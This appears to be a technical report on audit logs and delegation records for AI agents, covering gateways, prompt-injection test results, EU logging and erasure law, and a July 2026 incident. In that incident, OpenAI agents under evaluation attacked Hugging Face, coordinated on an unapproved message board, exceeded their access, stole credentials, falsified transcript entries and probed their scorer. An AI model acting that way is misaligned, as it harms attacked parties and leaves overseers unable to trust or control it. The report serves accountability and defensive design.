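Muruaga argues that the gateway's trail is complete because no action can run without evidence. Racioppi makes the same claim because the gateway sits between the agent and its tools. Both claims hold for actions that pass through a working gateway, but hash chains and timestamps cannot show whether the agent can also act without going through it.

Mandato tries to block routes around the gateway by having the tools accept connections only from the gateway, which proves its identity with a key. The agency can set this up for its own customer database, but not for an airline's public website, which will sell a seat to anyone with a card. An agent with an open internet connection and a stored card number could buy the ticket there, and the gateway's log would have no gap to reveal the purchase.

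Putting the agent's browser behind the gateway only partly solves this, because the gateway might record forty clicks without recording that the last one bought a ticket. Similarly, if an agent gets permission to run a program that then takes many actions, the log would contain one entry for all of them.

Hand-offs can also go unrecorded. If a main agent and a subagent run inside one program, the main agent can pass on a task as plain text without using a tool. Muruaga gives each agent in the chain its own signed scope, which the gateway's infrastructure must narrow and sign again at every hop, so a subagent needs a recorded place in the chain before it can act under its own name. But if the subagent did the reasoning and the main agent made the purchase, the record would name the main agent and omit the hand-off.

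The claim is weaker still when the deployer is the suspect. Muruaga assumes that no attacker can compromise the gateway or the store, which is sensible when the threat is a manipulated language model, but the agency runs both. It could run a second agent without a gateway, or cut off the end of the chain, and Muruaga accepts that nobody could detect that cut from the chain alone. Racioppi goes too far in claiming that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. The auditor would have to take the operator's word that the tools accept no other connections, and Racioppi's own account of the gap before each timestamp contradicts the claim.

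A strict gateway also makes the log a point of failure. If the store goes down for an hour, the agency's agents can't buy or cancel anything, which could be expensive if a free cancellation period ends in that hour. Someone who wants to disrupt the agency could attack the store instead of the agents. A backup store reduces the risk. Letting harmless actions continue without a record would also help, but the trail would then be complete only for the actions that someone had classed as important, and a manager under pressure might be tempted to exempt more of them.

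### Permitted but not wanted

Racioppi writes that constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*". A complete and unaltered trail may therefore prove that every action was within the agent's authority, even if the traveller ends up with the wrong ticket.

One part of Muruaga's evaluation used 510 cases from InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents. In these cases, the attacker tries to cause direct harm with a single action. The gateway admitted 60.4% of them, or about 308, because the agent was allowed to take that type of action. Distinguishing these attacks from legitimate requests would require checking details such as who receives a payment, and Muruaga leaves that to other software.

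Muruaga also simulated a fully compromised model by inserting an attacker's request after the agent's first legitimate step. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded. Twelve of those created calendar events during tasks that also involved writing something, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the attack from the legitimate work. Under Muruaga's design, each of these actions would get a valid record showing that it had met all six conditions, so an auditor who read the record as proof of the user's wishes would be wrong.

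The gateway must also have blocked some actions that the user wanted. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks with strict enforcement, and 8.6 points fewer when the test simulated a person who approved the requests that needed only approval. A log that includes refusals would at least let the deployer find the mistaken ones and correct the limits.

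Splitting a job into steps that are each permitted can hide an unwanted result. Muruaga's gateway can let an agent read confidential files or send outside email, but not both in one session. It does not keep a session's history after the session ends. In one test, the attacker read the data in one session and sent it in another, and the gateway allowed both steps. Each session's trail would look proper on its own, so an auditor would have to read the two together.

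More detailed limits would bring what an agent may do closer to what its principal wants, but a traveller can't list every preference in advance, and most wouldn't read the list. Keeping the original request helps more in a dispute, because a person can judge a €640 ticket against the words "a cheap flight" even if no limit mentions price. AP2 has a good reason to leave those words out, since it aims to protect the user's prompts. A mandate could instead include a hash of the request combined with random data, so that the agency would learn nothing from it. The traveller could reveal the request later if the ticket turned out to be wrong.

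## What records showed after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had ordinary logs, saved messages and transcripts of what the agents did, but no signed mandates or delegation records. The records they had were enough to identify whose agents were responsible, but only once the two companies compared them.

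Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds the date of the conference talk.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
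| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

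### How the two companies matched their records

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that a system of AI agents had attacked it, but not which model the agents used. Its logs covered only its own side of the attack. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, but nothing in the 19 July alert pointed to Hugging Face.

The link came from three matches on 20 July:

1. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.
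2. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack.
3. Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server, and the same outside account, had come up in its own investigation.

The credentials served as a shared trace identifier because the same values appeared in both companies' records. But nobody had planned this, and the match might not have happened if the agents had deleted the files. A matching credential is also weak evidence on its own, because the agents had found some of Hugging Face's user credentials exposed on the internet, where a different attacker could have found them too. The server name and the outside account made a coincidence much less likely.

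### Which records survived

| Record | Who held it | What it covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the attacker's actions | Hugging Face | More than 17,000 events | Which model was acting, and why |
| Copy of the message board | OpenAI | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent by other routes |
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | Actions and reasoning in about 1,300 runs | The time of each action, and some missing parts |

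One reported figure for the attack is about 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face's disclosure supports the rough scale but not the exact number. It counts more than 17,000 recorded events but also mentions tens of thousands of automated actions, so events and actions may not correspond one to one. By OpenAI's dates, the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems lasted three days. The five days probably start on 9 July, when the agents first ran code on an outside machine that they later used as a base.

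Hugging Face says in its disclosure that it analysed "the full attacker action log", which doesn't fit the claim that investigators could retrieve only some of the logs. "Full" presumably means everything the company recorded, which could still be less than everything the agents did. The gaps that investigators have measured are in OpenAI's data and are fairly small.

The measurements appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss an agent that only gave advice on the message board. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping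 set of 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for the board itself.

METR then tested the larger set by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had lost small parts, often when an agent's container reset, so METR could see a bit over 90% of that activity.

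An auditor would make the same kind of check by comparing the booking agency's records with the airline's. It worked because two systems had recorded the same events, but OpenAI ran both. It also couldn't reveal a message that someone had already deleted from the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

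OpenAI reports that it preserved the affected server's storage on 5 July, but it also told METR that moving to a fresh server the next day had erased the messages on an earlier message board. Both statements can be true if the messages survive only in the preserved copy, but METR saw only one transcript from before the move.

OpenAI also chose which dates the outside investigators examined, and it could remove non-public information from their report. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in its analysis. The investigators had far more access than outsiders normally get, but they still relied on the company they were investigating to find and supply the evidence.

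### Too much to read

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (short pieces of text). Three people could not read them in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model, and the rest ran an internal research model.

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One wrote up a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had described the change deceptively. METR found no case of an analysis agent lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

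The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The company reports finishing in hours what would usually take days.

The investigators gave different accounts of the agents' motive, even with the agents' reasoning available. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal solutions to their test. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer, the program that would mark their work, had been built. METR had its analysis agents classify 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. About 60 seemed to be mainly after the scorer and about 30 after solutions or other agents' transcripts, although the two motives were often hard to separate. This question could hardly have come up from Hugging Face's logs alone, because they recorded the agents' actions but not their reasons.

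### Transcripts with false entries

Many agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The scorer didn't do this, but the belief led some agents to look for ways to falsify what the transcript recorded.

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had succeeded at least once in making the transcript show one command when a different one had run. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot. More careful fakes would be harder to find, so the true number could be higher.

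OpenAI, by contrast, claims that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. It may mean different logs from the transcripts METR read. For those transcripts, METR's evidence is stronger because METR identifies a specific altered entry, while OpenAI makes only a general statement.

Signing the transcripts would not have fixed the false entries, but storing the transcripts outside the agents' reach helped protect them from later changes. Agents could edit log files inside their own containers, but the investigators used the separately stored transcripts. METR found no agent that managed to change an earlier entry in its transcript. This supports Kühlewind and Birkholz's advice to keep the recorder separate from the agent.

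### Tracing a message to an agent

Agents on the board used names they had made up, and anyone could post under any name. One agent apologised for accidentally posting as another and setting off an action. METR could identify who wrote a message only by finding the matching action in a transcript. With the larger set of transcripts, it could do this for almost any message, and it found that a name usually referred to only one agent.

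The server's own records were probably less useful for this. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential for the server that held the board, so a request made with that credential wouldn't have identified the agent.

On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages. At least 19 posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, well under 1% of the total. An agent could check that two messages were signed with the same key, but not who had created the key or whether anyone had approved its holder. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

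### Coordination without an approved hand-off

According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Nobody had approved the board, and OpenAI had given each agent its own task and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Some of the agents' activity resembled delegation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

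There was no approved hand-off for a delegation record to capture, because the coordinating agent had no authority over the others. An auditor who traced its assignments back would reach an agent that had appointed itself, not a principal who had asked for the attack. The auditor could fill in the delegator, delegatee and time fields, but would have no valid scope to enter.

Often there was no single delegatee either. Of about 63,000 messages that weren't parts of files, METR counted about 25,000 as addressed to particular agents. Many of the others offered ideas, results or credentials to anyone who read the board. Among the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, only 25 joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. The other 75 had apparently read what was going on and decided to take part. (METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.)

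The agents also developed their own rules for approving actions. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait, or "VETO" to stop a plan. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another noticed that nobody had posted a "HOLD" against using some credentials and took this as permission. A signed and complete log would be useful evidence of what happened, but a careless auditor could mistake these exchanges for real authorisations.

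OpenAI has an official tool that lets its agents create subagents and give them work, but the agents on the board weren't using it. A recorder attached only to that tool would have logged no hand-offs between them, and an auditor might have concluded that each had worked alone.

The missing records of hand-offs mattered less to Hugging Face than they would in the flight dispute, because OpenAI ran all the agents involved and it hardly matters to the victim which agent started the attack. If agents from several companies had used the board, each company could have blamed another's agent for organising the attack, and investigators would have needed every company's transcripts.

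### Missing evidence, slow detection and slow disclosure

Better records help most when the evidence is missing. In this case OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour for weeks before anyone acted on it adequately:

- By 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board during a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
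- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They replaced it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood the significance of the board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that the monitoring it now uses, which examines agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, but if it is right, nobody was reading evidence that already existed.

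The companies took less time to disclose the attack than to detect it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published its account three days later. OpenAI took nine days after the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to connect it to its own agents, but then informed Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. OpenAI took longer to disclose the board, first describing it publicly in August, about ten weeks after an internal team had seen it in use in May.

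OpenAI also revised its public account as it learned more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that a dated correction, unlike a silent one, preserves what a company knew and when. Adding to a log instead of overwriting it has the same benefit.

Access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took longer to detect and disclose. It happened on 18 June, OpenAI discovered it in August, and the government received notice on 10 September.

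| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July, to production systems | 18 June |
| OpenAI makes the discovery | 20 July, after 9 days | August, after 6 to 11 weeks |
| The affected party hears of it | Hugging Face detected the attack itself and heard from OpenAI on 20 July | 10 September, 10 to 40 days after the discovery |

OpenAI discovered the Medicare access weeks later, so at least some evidence of it must have survived. An additional signed record in June might have made the finding more certain, but it would have led to an earlier discovery only if somebody had checked it. It wouldn't have shortened the wait between discovery and notice, because OpenAI already knew about the access by then. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI spent that time confirming what had happened or deciding whom to tell.

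The two cases also differ in who noticed first. Hugging Face had detected the attack and started its own investigation, so OpenAI could compare records with it. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't compare records, so it depends on the company that runs the agents to find the evidence and report it.

### What each design might have added

Nobody has tested the designs in the earlier sections against this incident. The table is inference from how each one works.

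| Design | What it might have added | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform logs with signed hourly digests | Evidence that nobody had edited the files afterwards | False commands, which would have been in the files before signing |
| Actor chains in access tokens | The agents behind each request made with such a token | Requests made with stolen credentials |
| Human Delegation Provenance tokens | A signed copy of each agent's original task and limits | Assignments on the board, unless an agent asked the issuer to sign them |
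| Agent Identity Protocol | Refusal of out-of-scope requests by services that require its tokens | Services that accept ordinary credentials, as Hugging Face did |
| Intent Provenance Protocol | A way to withdraw authority from many agents at once | Agents that didn't check the registry |
| Records signed by both parties | A signed hash linking each recorded output to an agent | Any benefit from a second signature, since one company ran all the agents |
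| Independent logs and witnesses | Evidence that neither OpenAI nor its agents had later changed registered transcripts | Actions that never reached the log, and false entries |
| Shared audit identifiers | A chance for Hugging Face to recognise OpenAI's agents before 20 July | Requests from which an agent had removed the identifiers |
| Signed mandates and gateways | A record of each request at the gateway, and refusal of those outside the mandate | Misuse of permitted tools, and routes around the gateway |

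An independent log would probably have helped the investigators most. METR had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, and couldn't rule out that the board had been changed before OpenAI copied it. If OpenAI had sent hashes of the transcripts and the board to an outside witness every hour, METR could have checked for later changes itself.

The incident also weakens the case for storing records only inside the company. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to alter its monitoring records. But a log controlled by a separate team gives little protection if an agent can obtain that team's credentials, so a copy kept outside the company would be useful even to a company that fully trusts its own staff.

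A gateway might have prevented some of the harm, which none of the purely retrospective records could do. It would have needed better protection than the server that the agents used as a message board. That server was a limited kind of gateway, meant to control the agents' access to software packages, and they gained administrator control of it more than once. Before treating a gateway's log as complete, a deployer of agents this capable would have to test Muruaga's assumption that the gateway and its store are secure.

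## European logging duties and the right to erasure

Weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI still had transcripts that investigators could read. In Europe, two laws affect how long a company keeps such records. The AI Act requires some companies to log what their AI systems do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data a company can keep and for how long, and often lets people have their data erased.

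### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes:

- finding situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider, the company that put the system on the market, to monitor it afterwards
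- helping the deployer to monitor it in operation.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* adds that financial firms can keep these logs with their existing regulatory records, and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

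The same article tells developers their agent is "probably high-risk", which is doubtful. Its examples are agents that score credit applications, filter CVs, decide on healthcare benefits, price insurance or triage emergency calls. An agent that books flights does none of these things, so the agency in the flight dispute probably has no duty under Article 12.

A bank's agent for assessing loan applications would be a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Suppose that this agent asks another company's agent to check an applicant's income. The bank could probably serve Article 12's three purposes for logging by recording the time, the input, the credit score and any errors. If the income check could create a risk, the bank may have to record it in some form. But Article 12 doesn't require the record to identify the delegatee or to include the wording of the task or the authority that went with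 it.

The bank has to choose the fields itself because, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record. The institute's suggestions include tracing unwanted behaviour back to the input that caused it and detecting gradual changes in a system's performance. Both are useful for a single model, but an auditor couldn't use either to find out who delegated what to whom.

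Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a minimum list of log fields. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists them as the time of use, the database searched, the data that matched and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or outside copies, so a text file that the bank's staff can edit could satisfy its wording. Yet in their proposals for log formats, Emirdag labels Article 12 "tamper-resistant logging", and Sharif claims that its second paragraph requires logs to conform to recognised standards, though that paragraph contains only the three purposes.

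### New dates and unfinished standards

Many pages still give 2 August 2026 as the date when these duties begin. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
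|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, for example in employment, education or access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The bank's loan agent falls in the first row. Sharif's draft appeared more than three weeks after the Omnibus took effect but still gives the old date.

Technical standards could eventually settle what a log should contain. The two main candidates are prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on logging for AI systems. Neither was complete in April 2026. Sharif maps his format to both, but he mistakenly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems. The mapping therefore isn't reliable evidence that the format will conform.

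If the EU formally adopts a European standard for Article 12, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. That would give providers a strong reason to use whatever the standard specifies. If the standard omits delegation records, companies will need another reason to keep them.

### What the GDPR limits

Under the GDPR, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation).

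Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain cases, including when the company no longer needs the data, when they withdraw the consent on which the company relied, or when the processing was unlawful. The exceptions most relevant to delegation records let a company keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. Other exceptions cover freedom of expression, public health, archives and research.

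Once the AI Act's duties apply, a bank that receives an erasure request from a loan applicant after three months can refuse for the logs the Act requires it to keep. After seven months, the Act's six-month minimum has passed, and the bank needs another reason to refuse. Sharif recommends keeping high-risk systems' records for at least 12 months to allow for audits and investigations. That may be justified, but it needs a basis other than the Act's minimum.

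The booking agency would have to rely on the exception for legal claims. This exception lets the agency keep records of the hand-offs that led to the business-class ticket while the traveller is demanding a refund, but it doesn't cover the traveller's unrelated searches from last winter.

The design of a log can conflict with a valid request for erasure. Emirdag's profile forbids the custodian to delete a record after admitting it, but leaves requests for erasure to the custodian and defines no mechanism for them. If a record contains the traveller's name in readable form, the custodian cannot follow both the profile and the law once the traveller makes a valid request.

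### The European Data Protection Board's guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addresses this conflict in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The current version, 2.0, dates from 7 July 2026. Version 2.0 differs very little from the April 2025 draft, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

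The guidelines mainly concern ledgers of which many participants keep copies. They would apply if the agency published its hashes on a public blockchain. A ledger that one organisation runs for itself is partly outside their scope, though the Board suggests the same protective measures could be useful there. The GDPR applies to any log that contains personal data, whatever its structure.

The Board doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If a company can't delete a single entry and hasn't planned for this, it may have to delete the whole blockchain. The Board therefore recommends keeping personal data elsewhere and writing only a proof of its existence to the chain. It also recommends choosing another tool if nobody needs the strong integrity that a blockchain provides. In a report on the public consultation, the Board dismissed claims that the guidelines ban public blockchains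 (EDPB, 2026), but the guidelines clearly discourage using one for personal data.

The Board accepts that in some cases a later entry can cancel an earlier one, even though both remain visible. Correcting a record in an append-only log is therefore sometimes easier than erasing it, since the agency could add a correction without rewriting the chain.

### Why hashing a phone number isn't enough

A company might think that it can avoid the problem by storing only hashes, but someone can find a short, predictable input by guessing.

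Suppose that the agency's log contains the SHA-256 hash of a traveller's British mobile number. These numbers start with 07, followed by nine more digits, so there are at most a billion. A curious employee does the following:

1. Hash 07000000000 and compare the result with the hash in the log.
2. If they differ, do the same with 07000000001, and continue up to 07999999999.
3. When the two hashes match, the last number tried is the traveller's.

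An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes per second, so trying every number takes about 17 minutes. The employee can also save the results and use them to look up every other British mobile number in the log.

A salt, a long random value that the agency adds before hashing, prevents this:

```
without salt:  stored value = SHA-256(phone number)
with salt:     stored value = SHA-256(salt || phone number)
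```

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody can try them all, even for a single phone number. But the salt has to be secret. If it's in the log next to the hash, the employee can add it to each guess and find the number in another 17 minutes.

The EDPB considers unsalted hashes generally insufficient on a public blockchain, and treats even a salted hash as personal data. It expects companies to keep the salt confidential and off the blockchain. Once the company has deleted the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided the salt hasn't leaked and the hash function remains secure.

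A keyed hash works similarly but uses a secret key instead of a salt. If the agency used one key for all its travellers, deleting it for one of them would make everyone's hashes impossible to check, so each traveller needs a separate key.

Sharif's format hashes prompts, outputs and tool inputs without requiring a salt. It also has an optional "content fingerprint", a hash of an action's full contents, which Sharif claims nobody can reverse. That claim is reasonable for a long conversation with many unknown details, but it's wrong for a standard message in which only the phone number varies, because someone who knows the wording can hash the message with each possible number and compare the results with the fingerprint.

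### Erasing the data but keeping the log

If the traveller has received the refund and the agency has no remaining reason to keep the traveller's details, the agency can erase them in several ways without invalidating every later record.

**Keeping the contents elsewhere.** The log contains only a salted hash of each hand-off, and an ordinary database holds the text and the salt. To erase a hand-off, the agency deletes both. The airline may also have stored the text, and the GDPR generally requires the agency to tell recipients about an erasure. If the traveller has kept the text and the salt, they can still prove what the hash stood for.

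The agency can hash only the sensitive details, replacing the traveller's name and phone number with salted hashes and leaving the rest of the record readable. After the agency deletes the originals and the salts, an auditor can still read who delegated what to whom. But the rest of the record may identify the traveller if, for instance, it mentions an unusual route or a wheelchair.

**Destroying an encryption key.** The log contains the full record in encrypted form, and the agency erases it by destroying the key. Each traveller needs a separate key here too, and a forgotten backup of the key would undo the erasure. The encrypted text stays in the log, so someone could read it if the key had already leaked or if researchers later broke the encryption. The EDPB warns that even good encryption will become outdated if a blockchain lasts indefinitely. A salted hash is safer in this respect because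 it leaves no text to decrypt.

The EDPB also describes cryptographic commitments, which can give stronger protection. One well-known type, the Pedersen commitment, combines a message m with a random number r:

```
C = g^m × h^r
```

Here g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. For every possible message, some value of r would produce the same C. Once the agency has deleted m and r, C fits every message equally well, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal the real one. However, a future computer might find a second pair of m and r for the same C. The agency could then claim to have committed to a different message, so C would lose its value as evidence but would still protect the traveller's privacy.

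The guidelines list encryption and salted hashes as suitable measures in one part, but the part on erasure advises against putting encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain. The second passage may be about plain hashes, though it doesn't say so. A cautious deployer would use a commitment or keep the data off the blockchain altogether.

A record can be erased by replacing it with a deletion marker, which Sharif calls a tombstone. The marker keeps the original record's ID, time and link to the previous record, and gives the type of action and the reason for deletion. Its contents differ from the original's, so its hash doesn't match the one stored in the next record. The marker therefore also stores the original hash, which a checker accepts in place of a match.

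The marker can retain too much information. Sharif recommends keeping the content fingerprint in it, so the employee could still test guesses after the erasure. The original signature also stays, so anyone who can reconstruct the rest of the record can insert a phone number and check whether the signature verifies. Sharif's records can include a random value called a nonce, which would prevent this check if the agency had deleted every copy of the nonce. But the nonce is optional, and it wouldn't necessarily protect the fingerprint, which covers only the action's contents.

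A dishonest deployer could also use the marker to hide a delegation. The agency could replace the record of its hand-off to the airline with a marker that cites Article 17, even if the traveller never asked for erasure. The traveller could deny making the request, but the agency can't easily prove that somebody did without keeping personal data about them. One solution is for the deployer to send each person who requests erasure a signed confirmation that lists the IDs of the erased records, and to keep only a salted hash of it.

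**Redacting before signing.** Emirdag's profile removes sensitive values before a record ever reaches the log. Suppose the agency doesn't want to give the custodian the traveller's identifier. It would do the following:

1. Hash the value in the field principal_id.
2. Remove the value from the record.
3. Add a redaction receipt with the name of the field, the hash of the original value, the ID of the policy that required the redaction, and the time.
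4. Sign and register the redacted record.

The signature covers the redacted version, so it remains valid after the agency deletes the original value from its database. Until then, an authorised person with the original can hash it and compare the result with the receipt.

The April version of the receipt has no field for a salt, so a hidden phone number would be as easy to guess as in the example above. The admission rule requires only that records of payments and regulated data have at least one redaction receipt, so the agency could hide the traveller's identifier and leave their name in the summary of the request. The rule therefore does not ensure that these records never contain raw personal data, as Emirdag claims.

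The table compares what is left after erasure, assuming the log has signed records and every copy of the erased data is gone.

| Method | What an auditor can still verify | What the auditor can't check any more |
|---|---|---|
| Contents kept elsewhere | A signed record had this place in the log | What the hand-off was |
| Salted hashes of sensitive details | The readable parts, such as the two agents and the limits | Whose details they were |
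| Key destruction | The encrypted record hasn't changed | Anything it contained |
| Deletion marker | A record of this type existed, and its stored hash fits the next record | Its contents, and whether anyone requested the deletion |
| Redaction receipt | The whole redacted record, and which field the deployer hid | The hidden value |

Redaction and salted details preserve the most evidence, but the agency must decide in advance which details are sensitive. In the flight dispute, the word "cheap" might be in the same sentence as the traveller's name and reason for travel, so software that removes the whole sentence would also remove the main evidence.

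### What remains visible when the content is hidden

Suppose that an observer can see no messages at all, only these entries with a shared identifier:

| Time | Delegator | Delegatee |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent of user-482 | A cancer clinic's agent |
| 9:02 | The clinic's agent | A health insurer's agent |
| 9:10 | The agent of user-482 | An airline's agent |
| 9:11 | The agent of user-482 | The agent of a hotel near the clinic |

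The observer could reasonably guess that user-482, or someone close to them, is about to have treatment away from home. Erasing the text of the four messages wouldn't prevent that guess.

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three things a company learns from the audit context, the shared identifiers that travel with each call. The trace identifier shows that a larger job exists and roughly how big it is. The delegation chain gives the names or pseudonyms of everyone involved so far. The parent identifiers show how the job is structured, such as which agent split it into parts. They note that companies already use similar data from ordinary traces to profile accounts, and that attackers use it to study their targets.

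The EDPB considers that such metadata may be personal data if it could identify someone, even indirectly. The limits on storage therefore apply to the text of a traveller's request, the traveller's identifier, and the public key used to check the traveller's signatures on mandates. If the traveller always signs with the same key, anyone who sees several mandates can link them, even without a name. Using a new key for each mandate prevents this, but an auditor then needs a list of which keys belonged to the traveller.

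### Identifiers that only some parties can link

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to make the records harder to link, such as using a different identifier for each service. The airline might record the trip as a7f3 while the hotel records it as k92d, so that the two companies can't combine their records by searching for trip-77.

To reconstruct the trip, an auditor needs the list that connects a7f3 and k92d. The company behind the user's agent would probably keep this list, and that company may itself be a suspect. If it deletes the airline's entry, the sale remains in the airline's log, but the auditor can no longer link it to this trip. To make this harder, the company could register a salted hash of the list with an independent log on the day of the booking. The auditor would then at least know that a list had existed and could reject an altered one.

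Separate identifiers don't guarantee privacy either. If the airline and a payment company both recorded €640 at 10:05, they could match the two entries by amount and time.

Another option is to encrypt the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The airline stores a value it can't interpret, and the auditor decrypts the values from all the companies and finds trip-77 in each. The user's agent has to encrypt the identifier afresh for every service, because two companies with the same encrypted value could use it to link their records. The agent also has to give the booking agency a supply of these values to pass on to airlines.

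This keeps the suspect from controlling the link, but somebody has to choose the auditor before anything goes wrong. If that auditor loses the key or closes down, nobody can use the identifiers. A court that appoints a different expert would need the original auditor's cooperation.

The companies also can no longer compare records themselves. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link between their systems on 20 July because both could read the same credentials and server name. If the only link had been an identifier that only an auditor could read, they would have had to bring in the auditor first.

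A third proposal is to hide the earlier part of the chain when a job leaves a company. The agency would replace the identities of the traveller and the user's agent with an arbitrary code and keep its own record of whom the code stands for. The airline would then learn only that the job came from the agency. This also makes erasure fairly simple, since the agency can delete its record without changing the airline's log. But an auditor who starts from the airline's log has to ask the agency who is behind the code, and the agency can refuse or claim to have erased the record.

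Separate identifiers and a registered list are probably enough for an ordinary flight. Encryption to an auditor is harder, but it may be worth doing for the trip to the clinic, because the links alone reveal so much.

### Weight in court under eIDAS

The EU's eIDAS Regulation sets rules for electronic signatures, timestamps and related services. A 2024 revision added electronic ledgers, which it defines as sequences of electronic records that ensure the integrity and chronological order of those records. This definition doesn't require a blockchain, so a hash chain or transparency log could presumably meet it.

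A court may not reject a ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or because it isn't "qualified". If a ledger is qualified, the law also presumes that its records are in the correct order and that nobody has altered them. One or more qualified trust service providers, companies that have passed an official assessment and remain under supervision, must create and manage such a ledger. The ledger must also establish where its records came from, keep them in a unique order and make any later change immediately detectable.

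The agency's own hash chain therefore isn't qualified unless the agency becomes such a provider, and neither is a public blockchain that no such provider manages. Both are still admissible as evidence, but the agency might have to pay an expert to explain to the court why it should trust them. Emirdag's independent custodian could offer a qualified ledger if it became such a provider, though the profile doesn't require this.

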